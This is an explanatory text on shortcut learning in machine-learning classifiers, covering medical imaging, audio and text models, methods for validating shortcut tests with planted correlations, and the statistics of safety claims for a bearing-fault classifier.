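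*AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a March 2026 news release from the University of Warwick, summarises a study of this problem that Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues published in Nature Biomedical Engineering. They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers and compared leading machine-learning methods. Accuracy fell substantially when they tested the models within groups such as tumours with MSI or high-grade breast cancers. The release gives no figures for these groups, so it doesn't show whether the models fell to chance or kept some ability to detect the mutations.

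Dawood and colleagues also compared the networks with a simpler predictor, tumour grade, which pathologists assign based on how abnormal the cells look. For some tasks, according to the release, the networks' accuracy was just over 80%, against about 75% for grade alone. If guessing would score 50%, grade alone beats chance by about 25 points and the networks by about 30. Similar scores don't prove that the networks rely on grade, but testing them among tumours of the same grade examines this more directly.

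In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) trained a network on images from 731 patients to predict many genetic changes at once, and tested it on 645 patients from two other groups. The AUROC was 0.93 for MSI. It was 0.86 for mutations in the gene RNF43 and 0.78 for those in BRAF, which both tend to accompany MSI, but only 0.65 for KRAS mutations, which are less common in tumours with MSI.

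Gustav and colleagues then divided the patients by both MSI and mutation. Tumours with MSI tended to get high BRAF scores even when BRAF was not mutated, and tumours with a BRAF mutation but no MSI tended to get low ones, so the network relied heavily on the appearance of MSI. It had probably learned something about the individual mutations too, because its AUROCs for the genetic changes were between 0.60 and 0.70 among patients without MSI, where a pure MSI detector would have scored about 0.50. Pathologists who reviewed the image regions that mattered most to the network noticed small clusters of cells breaking away from the tumour's edge, which may be a sign of BRAF mutations in tumours without MSI.

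Gustav and colleagues also trained a version of the network without MSI as a target. The BRAF score barely changed, falling from 0.77 to 0.76 in one test group and from 0.83 to 0.82 in the other. Even without the MSI labels, the images still contained visible signs of MSI, and the remaining targets included mutations that accompany it.

### Ranking possible confounds with G-AUDIT

Researchers can form groups only once they suspect a particular confound. Drenkow and colleagues' G-AUDIT, which follows *Data AUDIT* (2023), ranks a dataset's recorded attributes as possible shortcuts before anyone trains a disease classifier. A classifier can exploit an attribute only if it helps predict the label and is visible in the input, so G-AUDIT scores each attribute on both.

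The first score, utility, measures how much an attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the invented example, half of all tumours are mutated, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Among tumours with the pattern, 80% are mutated, and among those without it, 20% are. Either proportion has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, so the pattern has a utility of 0.28 bits. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust for the agreement that chance would produce.

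The second score, detectability, measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the input alone. If the disease changes the image, a network might predict the attribute by recognising the disease. To prevent this, Drenkow and colleagues train separate networks for patients with each label, which is a form of stratification.

They applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images that researchers use to train classifiers of malignant and benign lesions.

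| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The original image size and the year were the most likely shortcuts. The size can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image, although it doesn't affect whether a lesion is malignant. Drenkow and colleagues had first resized every image to the same dimensions, so the networks must have inferred the original size from other traces. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had no utility, which makes it an unlikely shortcut in this dataset. A classifier could still be less accurate for some skin colours for other reasons, such as a shortage of training images.

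The utilities look small, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much a shortcut of that strength could reduce performance. They added an artificial mark to the training images, made it about as informative as the real attributes, and reversed its relation to the label in the test images. The AUROC fell by about 0.2. This drop is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and the reversal was complete.

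G-AUDIT examines data rather than a trained classifier, so a high rank shows only that a classifier could use an attribute as a shortcut. It also can't distinguish confounds from causes. For example, age has a fairly high utility in the table, but older people do get more skin cancer, and a dermatologist may reasonably consider age. Drenkow and colleagues leave that distinction to medical experts.

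### Photoacoustic devices that leave fingerprints

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, varied a confound's utility while keeping its detectability high. In photoacoustic imaging, a laser pulse slightly warms tissue, which expands and emits ultrasound. The resulting images can show how much oxygen the blood carries. The team used them to detect peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the legs.

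The four devices Bender and colleagues examined were all the same model, but each left its own traces in the images. One had broken sensors, for example, and another had sensors that responded slightly too early. After the researchers corrected the images for these and other differences, a network could still identify which of two devices had produced an image, with an AUROC of 1.0 on whole images and 0.98 on patches only 3 mm across.

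For the disease classifiers, they used calf images of 295 people from three clinical studies at one German hospital, 142 of them healthy and 153 with the disease. Each person's images came from one of the same two devices. They set aside a test set of 64 people, with 16 for each combination of device and health. From the rest, they drew training sets of 96 people in which the device and the disease were correlated to different degrees. They measured this with the phi coefficient,

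φ = (N₁d N₂h − N₂d N₁h) / √(N₁ N₂ Nd Nh),

where N₁d is the number of diseased people imaged with device 1, N₂h is the number of healthy people imaged with device 2, and so on. Every training set had 48 people from each device and 48 with the disease. The formula then gives these groups:

| φ in training | Device 1, healthy | Device 1, diseased | Device 2, healthy | Device 2, diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
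| 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| −0.25 | 30 | 18 | 18 | 30 |
| −0.5 | 36 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| −1 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 48 |

Every row has the same number of training examples and the same share of diseased people, so these can't explain the differences between the classifiers. At φ = −0.5, the classifier's recognition rate for healthy people was 50 percentage points higher on device 1 than on device 2 (95% interval 19 to 75), while its rate for diseased people was 31 points lower (0 to 62). We would expect this from a classifier that partly relies on "device 1 means healthy". The bias was already noticeable at φ = ±0.25, and at ±1 the labels depended on the device alone. With balanced training data, Bender and colleagues found no significant difference between the devices.

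The group results also show how misleading an ordinary test set would have been. If half the people in a test set are diseased and half come from each device, its balanced accuracy (BA) depends on its own correlation as follows:

BA(φ) = BA(0) + (φ/4)(ΔTPR − ΔTNR).

Here ΔTPR is the accuracy for diseased people on device 1 minus that on device 2, and ΔTNR is the same difference for healthy people. The formula is a shorter form of the equations Bender and colleagues give. For the classifier trained at φ = −0.5, the two differences are −0.31 and 0.50. Its balanced accuracy would be about 10 points higher on a test set with the same correlation as the training data than on a balanced test set. If the correlation were reversed to 0.5, it would be about 10 points lower.

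The network was especially prone to use the device as a shortcut because the device was much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUROC was only about 0.77 even with balanced data. A weak correlation may do less harm where the disease is easier to see or the devices differ less. The two devices were different versions of the same model, so some of the effect may come from the change of version. Balancing the training data removed the bias but left the device information in the network's early layers, which is another case of a network containing information that its labels do not noticeably depend on.

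### Small groups and unrecorded confounds

Stratified testing leaves fewer people in each group, and the rarest combinations are often the most informative. With 16 people in each group, one person changes the accuracy by more than 6 points. When the photoacoustic classifier was trained on balanced data, its accuracy differed between devices by 7 points for healthy people and 13 points for diseased people. The intervals included both zero and differences of more than 30 points. The test is therefore much stronger evidence that balancing reduced the bias than that it eliminated it.

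Gustav and colleagues had the same difficulty. Among their test patients without MSI, 39 had a mutation in BRAF, 20 in RNF43 and only 3 in BMPR2. If the AUROC in that group were 0.65 and there were about 500 unmutated tumours for comparison, a standard approximation would give a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.75 with 39 mutated tumours. With 3, the interval would be about 0.31 to 0.99, which includes both guessing (0.5) and near-perfect detection.

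To estimate how much a score might change by chance, researchers can draw random groups with the same numbers of mutated and unmutated tumours as the real ones. If the score in the group without MSI is lower than in nearly all the random groups, the small number of patients is unlikely to explain the drop.

Confounds can also overlap so much that no useful comparison remains. In one set of medical notes that Drenkow and colleagues examined, all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. Within obstetrics, no analysis can separate the effect of sex from that of the specialty.

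Researchers can't group data by a confound that nobody recorded. Bender and colleagues point out that even a single device changes as its sensors age or engineers update its software. If researchers image the healthy volunteers first and the patients a year later, the sensors' age will match the label. Grouping by device won't reveal this, but the date of each image would. Broad groups also leave part of a confound in place. Among people over 60, for instance, those with a disease may still be older on average, so a classifier that recognises only age could score above chance within the group.

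Testing on external data can reveal the combined effect of confounds that nobody has identified. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* covers 13 clinical datasets with 207,487 patients, including X-rays, heart recordings and written discharge summaries. Compared with tests on external datasets, ordinary testing overestimated accuracy by 20% on average, which the researchers attribute to bias in how hospitals collected the data. For example, a hospital may use special scan settings for patients with suspected lung disease and general settings for other patients. The researchers also propose a way to estimate the external score from the original data alone, and their estimates were within 4% of the measured scores on average. Neither the measured gap nor the estimated score shows which confound is responsible.

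### Variables that are partly cause and partly confound

Grouping patients can also remove real evidence of disease, a mistake known as over-adjustment. For example, severe pneumonia clouds more of the lung than mild pneumonia, but severity may also be a confound because the sickest patients often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine. Comparing only equally ill patients removes the clue from the machine, but it also removes much of the visible difference that pneumonia makes, so even a classifier that detects real signs of pneumonia would score lower.

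The invented tumour results would look the same if the mutation had caused the tissue pattern. The classifier would still score 74% overall and 50% within each group, but it would be detecting an effect of the mutation, and doctors recognise many diseases by their effects. Whether the pattern is a shortcut depends on how it arises, which the table doesn't show.

Gustav and colleagues make a similar point about MSI. They call the tissue changes that accompany it "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder", because the changes reflect several genetic alterations that occur together. On this view, the weaker results within groups show that the network can't distinguish these alterations well, but the shared appearance is still real biology. The same question applies to grade in the Warwick study. If a mutation makes a tumour grow more aggressively, a higher grade may be one of its effects,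 and some of the fall in accuracy within high-grade tumours would come from discarding that effect.

As with load in the factory, the answer depends partly on the classifier's purpose. MSI is a useful clue for deciding which tumours to send for molecular testing first. But a doctor choosing a drug that acts on mutated BRAF needs a classifier that is also right about patients who have either the BRAF mutation or MSI but not both.

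Grouping data by a shared effect of several causes, which statisticians call a collider, can even create an association between those causes where none existed. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of trauma and disease, which can both lead to death. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease, even if injuries and disease are unrelated in the whole population. Drenkow and colleagues therefore do not train separate networks for each label when the recorded data help determine the label, as in predicting deaths in intensive care.

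Checking the asthma rule only among patients in intensive care, who all received similar treatment, runs into the same problem. Suppose a hospital has 100 pneumonia patients with asthma and 100 without, and half of each group are severely ill. Severely ill patients die 20% of the time and the others 4%, whether or not they have asthma. The hospital sends everyone with asthma to intensive care, but only the severely ill patients without it. In intensive care, 12 of the 100 patients with asthma die (12%), compared with 10 of the 50 without it (20%). Asthma again looks protective, this time because the hospital admitted the two groups to intensive care by different standards.

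Researchers can avoid this mistake by listing, before they look at the scores, which variables could be effects of the disease or of how doctors responded to it. Grouping by scanner is usually safe if the hospital assigned scanners without regard to the patient's condition. If staff sent the sickest patients to a particular machine, grouping by scanner raises the same problem as grouping by severity.

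## Testing the tests with planted shortcuts

Engineers rarely know what an ordinary classifier relies on, so they can't tell whether a test's result for it is correct. To find out how far to trust a test, they can plant a shortcut by adding a spurious correlation to the training data, then train classifiers on those data and check whether the test flags them. They also need to test classifiers trained without the correlation, because a test that flags every classifier would catch every planted shortcut.

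### Sensitivity and specificity

Two percentages describe how well a test did:

sensitivity = flagged models that learned the shortcut / all models that learned it

specificity = unflagged models that did not learn it / all models that did not learn it

Doctors use the same measures for diagnostic tests, with patients in place of models. Suppose engineers apply the load rule to 80 classifiers and get these invented results:

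| | Fails the load rule | Passes the load rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learned "high load means faulty" | 34 | 6 |
| Did not learn it | 4 | 36 |

The load rule has a sensitivity of 34/40, or 85%, and a specificity of 36/40, or 90%. If the engineers required more violations before failing a classifier, they would get fewer false alarms but also miss more shortcuts. They therefore have to set the threshold before they count, using other classifiers.

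### Confirming which models learned the shortcut

A model doesn't always learn a planted correlation. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) used 40 datasets of measurements such as heart recordings and a robot's acceleration. They added a spike to the start of every training example in one of two classes and left the test data unchanged. Accuracy fell from 90% to 49% in one dataset, but only 24 of the 40 showed a clear effect. Counting the other 16 as missed detections would have made any shortcut test look worse than it was.

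Ibarra and colleagues' own test checks whether a single moment in the series dominates the model's gradients, which measure how strongly each input number affects the training error. It flagged 19 of the 24 models that had learned the spike and none of the 24 trained on the original data, for a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 100%. However, the highest score among the models trained on the original data was 0.146, just below the threshold of 0.15. They do not describe choosing the threshold on separate datasets, so the specificity could be lower on new data.

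In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) confirmed more directly that models relied on planted shortcuts. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of X-rays or dog photographs. After training, they took images that lacked the feature and that the model assigned to other classes, added the feature, and measured how often the model switched to the class it had been planted in. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every planted feature.

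A probe would not be a good way to confirm that a network relies on a shortcut. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In one training set, 99.5% of the images fitted a pattern linking the fluid to the patient's sex, while another set was balanced. A probe recovered sex about equally well from both networks (AUROCs of 92.4% and 90.9%), although the first network was much less accurate on its worst-performing group of patients.

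### Five planted correlations in audio

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, planted shortcuts by selecting recordings instead of editing them. Their classifiers sorted clips into applause, dog, bird, car and liquid. To plant laughter as a shortcut for applause, they used only applause clips that also contained laughter, and only clips without laughter for the other classes. For each of five pairs of sounds, they trained one classifier with the planted shortcut and a clean one for comparison.

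The test finds the moments in a clip that most affect the classifier's output and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model reduces the descriptions of 30 clips to a short list of recurring sounds. The test keeps a sound if at least three of the six models agree on it.

To find out which shortcuts the classifiers had learned, Bolaños and colleagues tested them on target clips with and without the accompanying sound. Each score below is the average of two percentages, the share of target clips classified correctly and the share of other clips classified correctly.

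| Target and accompanying sound | Score with the sound | Score without it | Sounds the method named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3 | 86.8 | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 89.7 | 76.7 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7 | 57.9 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 88.9 | 71.3 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 79.1 | 79.7 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

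The first four drops were statistically significant, so Bolaños and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned four of the five shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of them but described wind only as "continuous sound". It did not list a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned that shortcut.

The evidence that the bird classifier relied on wind is weaker than it looks in the table. The clips with and without wind are different recordings, and the clean bird classifier also did better on the windy ones (84.5 against 76.2). The windy clips may therefore be easier, which could account for about 8 of the 18 points.

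Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their scoring could easily have missed them, because a clean classifier passed whenever the method identified its target sound, even if it also identified others. For the clean applause classifier, the method also identified "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The researchers trace the beeps to music that the silencing had cut short, and suggest that such results can reveal shortcuts nobody planted. Either the classifier did rely on music, and so was not clean, or "beep" was a false alarm that the scoring didn't count.

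### How little four detections prove

If "continuous sound" counts as a detection, the method found four shortcuts out of four. A test with a true sensitivity of s detects four out of four with probability s⁴. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the sensitivity at which this probability is 2.5%:

s = 0.025^(1/4) ≈ 0.40.

A test that misses 60% of shortcuts would still detect four out of four about once in 40 attempts. The Wilson formula used earlier gives a lower limit of 51% for sensitivity, but it is an approximation and less reliable with so few cases. If "continuous sound" counts as a miss, the result is three out of four, and the interval runs from 19% to 99%. Specificity is also uncertain. Even if none of the six classifiers without a learned shortcut produced a false alarm, the lower limit would be only 54%.

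Ten detections out of ten would raise the lower limit to 69%, and reaching 90% would take 36 out of 36. The models must also be reasonably independent. Testing 36 classifiers trained on the same recordings with different random seeds shows how the test works on those recordings, but provides little evidence about how it works on others.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Unlike researchers who plant a shortcut, engineers with a real classifier often don't know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues studied this difference for three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, scores for human-defined concepts, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

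Attribution maps often highlighted a planted tag, even for models that did not rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues scored each map from 0 to 1 for its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For hand X-rays, four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 on normal models. For dog photographs, they scored 0.71 to 0.88 on models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 on normal models, so a map that highlighted the tag was little evidence of a shortcut. When the images contained no tag, the maps gave little sign of a problem with the model. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

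They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people who had not heard about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a flawed classifier was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. Among people who had heard about them, only those who saw concept scores rejected the flawed classifier, with a median rating of 2.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain useful information that people can't see. For each planted feature, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it on images of simple shapes. They then trained another classifier to identify from a model's explanations whether it had been trained with the shortcut, and tested it on 30 held-out models of each kind. It was right 72–83% of the time using attribution maps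 and 80–89% using influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. But it had learned from models with the same planted feature, so these results don't show that it would find an unfamiliar one.

Engineers can test a classifier by removing the strikes from a bearing recording, even if they don't suspect a particular confound. Whoever judges the results should still not know which classifiers have the planted shortcut.

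### Raising the correlation in steps

A test should respond more strongly to a classifier that relies more on a shortcut. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, checked this with medical images. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to add or remove features such as pacemakers. They trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the images with the diagnosis also had the feature. At 50%, the feature was equally common in images without the diagnosis, so it didn't help predict the label.

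The table shows how much the edits changed the classifier's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged without regard to direction.

| Diagnosis and planted shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% (balanced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The response grew with the correlation in all three cases. But the balanced classifiers also responded, probably because the edits disturbed other parts of the image, so the last column works like a noise floor. At 75%, the responses for pacemakers and rulers were barely above that floor.

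The direction of the change separates the classifiers better. Removing a pacemaker lowered the average confidence in an enlarged heart by 0.40 at 100% and by 0.14 at 75%, but raised it by 0.01 in the balanced case. Averaging cancels out disturbances in opposite directions but preserves the effect of a shortcut.

The diffusion model could also have learned the correlation between pacemakers and heart disease. It might then make the heart look healthier whenever it removes a pacemaker, which would change even a good classifier's answer. To limit this, Weng and colleagues confined the edits to a small area and guided them with a pacemaker detector trained only on diseased patients.

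*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a coloured patch on photographs of dogs. As more of the dog photographs in the training set had the patch, the classifier became less accurate on patched ships and labelled more of them as dogs.

### UNMASK and known shortcuts in text

Researchers can also validate a test on shortcuts that arose naturally, if earlier work has established which models use them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) did this with the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Its main task uses the MNLI dataset, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negative words such as "never" are more common in contradictions, so a model can guess "contradiction" from such a word alone.

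UNMASK looks for such shortcuts in four steps:

1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that gives "true" or "false" for any example, such as whether the second sentence contains a negative word.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. For MNLI, this and other filters reduced 625 candidates to 10.
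3. Another language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a third language model checks the meaning.
4. A pattern counts as a verified shortcut if its removal lowers the probability the classifier gives to the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.

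UNMASK verified nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, including the known reliance on negative words and on words shared by the two sentences. The pattern most strongly associated with a label, "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, failed verification for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't mean a model uses it. But they report an average drop of 7.4 points for this pattern, larger than for two that passed. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to verify it.

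The negative control used words such as "excellent" in film reviews. These words are real evidence of the reviewer's opinion, so UNMASK should not call them shortcuts. Of the 13 patterns tested, it verified none as shortcuts, and the average shifts were under 1 point. Much like a sham edit, this control shows that rewriting alone barely affected the classifier. The control covered only BERT, trained once on each of two datasets.

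Faulty edits may matter more for MNLI. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, the original label was still correct for 94. A good classifier should change its answer for the other six, which could lower the average probability by up to 6 points. That is close to the drop of just under 7 points for the weakest verified patterns.

On CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, UNMASK verified all ten patterns for both models when it removed overlapping patterns together. When UNMASK removed them one at a time, nine also passed for BERT. Six of the ten patterns contained words for religious, racial or other groups. These words covered six of the eight groups that the dataset records, all except men and women.

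The largest effect, a drop of about 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot". Insults are a doubtful example of a shortcut because they are evidence of toxicity, just as "excellent" is evidence of a good review. Removing them may also make a comment less toxic, and if so, the classifier's changed prediction was correct.

### How planted shortcuts differ from natural ones

Planted shortcuts are usually strong and simple. In the audio study, every training clip of the target class contained the accompanying sound, and Ibarra and colleagues put the same spike in every example of one class. Adebayo and colleagues left out models that relied only moderately on a shortcut. Natural correlations are often weaker, though even a weak one can bias a classifier, as in the photoacoustic study. So sensitivity measured on strong planted shortcuts probably overstates the share of natural ones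 a test would find.

A natural shortcut may also be invisible to people. Achara and colleagues studied sex as a shortcut in chest X-rays and brain scans, where a network can use cues that doctors can't readily identify. They compared the regions important to a disease classifier with those important to a network trained to predict sex, after adjusting for the regions that a balanced disease classifier used. For the X-rays, the agreement between the regions fell towards zero as they raised the share of training images that went against the link between sex and disease from 0.5% to 40%. Researchers can therefore vary the strength of an invisible shortcut in steps, if they have a record of the variable behind it.

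Natural shortcuts can overlap with real evidence, too. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) examines systems that distinguish real voices from fake ones. Altering the parts of a recording without speech leaves the voice intact, so a drop in performance is good evidence of a shortcut. Altering the frequencies may also hide signs of a fake, so a drop could come from disrupting a shortcut or from hiding real evidence. A tag planted in the corner of an X-ray doesn't overlap with real evidence, so a test that works on the tag may still fail on shortcuts that do. Researchers could make their trials more realistic by planting weak correlations, or several at once. They could also report the test's sensitivity separately for each correlation strength.

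### An experiment for the load rule

None of these studies used a physics rule as the test. The closest was by Li and colleagues, who inserted ten faults into prediction software and detected five of them with their rules, but those were programming faults, not shortcuts that a model had learned. The literature is scattered, so a study that tests a physics rule against planted shortcuts may exist elsewhere. Engineers could run one for the load rule as follows.

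The experiment uses 80 bearings, half healthy and half faulty, each recorded at low and high load. It includes only faults whose strikes are clearly detectable at both loads. Each classifier trains on one recording from each of 40 randomly chosen bearings, 20 healthy and 20 faulty.

| Planted correlation | Faulty bearings recorded at high load | Healthy bearings recorded at high load |
|---|---|---|
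| None | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Weak | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Strong | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Complete | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Every row has the same amount of data and the same share of faulty bearings, so only the correlation with load differs. The engineers train at least 36 classifiers for each row, because with fewer, even a perfect result would leave the lower limit below 90%. The true uncertainty will be somewhat larger because the training sets share many bearings.

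The engineers split the other 40 bearings into two halves. To confirm which classifiers learned the shortcut, they use the known labels on the first half to check whether each classifier calls healthy bearings faulty more often at high load. A colleague who doesn't know the results then applies the load rule to the second half without using the labels, with a threshold fixed beforehand. If both checks used the same bearings, they might agree only because of some peculiarity of those bearings.

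The same design works for sensor position. Two sensors record each bearing simultaneously, and the engineers train the classifier on one sensor's recordings of faulty bearings and the other's recordings of healthy ones. This isolates the shortcut better than varying the load does, because changing the load also changes the motor's speed, while simultaneous recordings share the same load, speed and wear.

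The engineers could also add a faint electrical hum to the faulty training recordings. The table shows the expected results for classifiers that rely on a single cue.

| What the classifier relies on | Change the load | Change the sensor | Remove the strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Sensor position | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Electrical hum | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The strikes | Pass | Pass | Pass |

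For the last column, the test recordings need to contain the cue that led the classifier to output "faulty", such as the hum. If classifiers that rely on sensor position also failed the load rule, the rule would be detecting general instability, and a failure would not be evidence that a classifier relies on load.

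## What a test result can support in safety-critical use

Suppose a factory wants to use a bearing classifier to stop machines before a failing bearing injures someone, but the classifier fails the load rule. The engineers might conclude that it breaks the rule, that it relies on load, or that it is unsafe in this factory, and each conclusion needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
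|---|---|
| The classifier breaks the load rule. | Its label changes with the load more often than noise can explain, for bearings to which the rule applies. |
| The classifier relies on load. | The changes follow the load itself, not the speed, faint strikes or general instability. |
| The classifier is unsafe in this factory. | Its errors cause more harm than the factory accepts, even with the other safeguards in place. |

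### From a broken rule to a safety claim

A classifier that fails the test is more likely to rely on load if that shortcut is common. In the invented trial of the load rule, 85% of the classifiers that had learned the shortcut failed, but so did 10% of the others. If 10 in every 100 classifiers rely on load, 8 or 9 of those would fail, along with 9 of the other 90. About half of the failures would be false alarms, so the engineers need follow-up checks, such as varying the speed at a constant load.

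To judge safety, they also need to know how often the errors would happen in the factory and what would follow from them:

injuries per year = faults per year × share missed × share not caught by other checks × share that injure someone

Suppose the factory has 200 bearing faults a year, 60 in machines at low load and 140 in machines at high load. A classifier that relies partly on load misses 40% of the faults at low load and 5% of those at high load, or 24 + 7 = 31 a year. If mechanics find 90% of the missed faults on their rounds and 1 in 50 of the rest injures someone, the factory can expect 31 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.062 injuries a year, or one about every 16 years. Without the rounds, it can expect one about every 19 months with the same classifier and the same test result.

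A classifier can also be dangerous without relying on load. One that misses 30% of faults at either load would miss 60 a year, nearly twice as many. If it missed the same faults at both loads, it would pass the load rule.

### What a test without violations can show

A pass covers only the rules the engineers wrote and the conditions they tested. If they tested loads up to 3 horsepower, they have no result for 5 horsepower or for a different sensor position. A classifier can also pass a rule trivially, for example by never outputting the label the rule concerns.

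Even under the tested conditions, a classifier that never broke the rule in the test may still break it occasionally. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Only the upper limit matters here, so the whole 5% goes on one side, unlike in the two-sided intervals used earlier. The table gives the approximate number of independent cases needed.

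| Upper limit on the violation rate | Cases needed with no violations | Cases needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Even a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. If the classifier checks 100 machines every hour, it makes 876,000 checks a year, so that rate would mean about 88 violations a year.

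These limits suit rules that noise rarely breaks, such as the rule that a traffic light is not both red and green. For the load rule, the engineers shouldn't expect a perfect result. With a noise floor of 4%, even a classifier that ignored load would have only about 5 chances in a million of keeping the same label within each of 300 independent pairs. If a classifier did get a perfect result, the engineers should check whether it gives every recording the same label.

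### Counting machines and patients

The formula requires independent cases, so engineers should count machines, not segments of a recording. They could cut about two hours of vibration data from one machine into 30,000 quarter-second segments, but they would still have tested only one machine.

Suppose the engineers test 30 pairs of recordings from each of ten bearings and find no violations. If they treated all 300 pairs as independent, the upper limit on the violation rate would be 1%. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the 300 pairs contain as much information as 44 independent ones, which raises the limit to about 7%. If all the pairs from a bearing always give the same result, the engineers have ten independent cases, and the limit is 26%.

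The number of bearings also limits what a test on public data can support. The Hanoi dataset has 33 bearings. If a classifier broke a rule for none of them, it could still break that rule for up to about 9% of similar bearings. This limit assumes that the 33 bearings are a random sample of those the classifier will monitor, but bearings with machined pits are not a random sample of bearings that wear out in a factory.

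In medicine, the unit is usually the patient. If a classifier breaks no rules on 300 X-rays from 60 patients, the cautious count is 60 cases, and the upper limit on the rate of rule violations is 5%. For a confound that varies between hospitals, such as the type of scanner, the patient is too small a unit, because adding patients from the same hospital doesn't test the classifier on another hospital's scanner.

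### How repeated use wears out a test

Developers often test a classifier, try to fix the problems and test it again. Suppose they test twenty versions in a row on 300 cases each, and every version has a true violation rate of 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of showing no violations. If the results are unrelated, the chance that at least one version passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The developers can allow for this by using more cases. To keep the total chance of a false pass at 5% over the twenty attempts, they must limit it to 0.25% for each attempt, which takes about 600 cases instead of 300. They can use the same 600 cases every time if they see only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass. Until then, every result is "fail", so they can't use the results to fit a version to particular cases.

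The calculation no longer holds if the developers see which recordings broke the rule. They could then adjust the classifier until it handles those recordings correctly without improving it on any others. Testing each attempt on new bearings would solve this problem, but the rule would no longer be held out.

A colleague outside the team could hold back one rule and one set of bearings and use them once, just before release. If the classifier fails and the developers change it, they need another rule for the next final check.

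### Rules enforced while the system runs

Engineers can also build a rule into the finished system to check each output and correct or block any that breaks it. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) described such checks in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. One of their assertions flagged a car that a video model detected, lost and detected again within a few frames, since real cars don't vanish and reappear. Kang and colleagues proposed using such flags to catch errors during operation and to choose examples for further training.

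When a system corrects every violation, its final outputs always follow the rules, whatever the classifier relies on. The invented traffic-light classifier, for example, labelled 45 lights both red and green. Suppose the system keeps only the colour with the higher score, and that colour is right for 30 of the lights. The other 15 get the wrong colour, but anyone who sees only the final outputs will find no violation.

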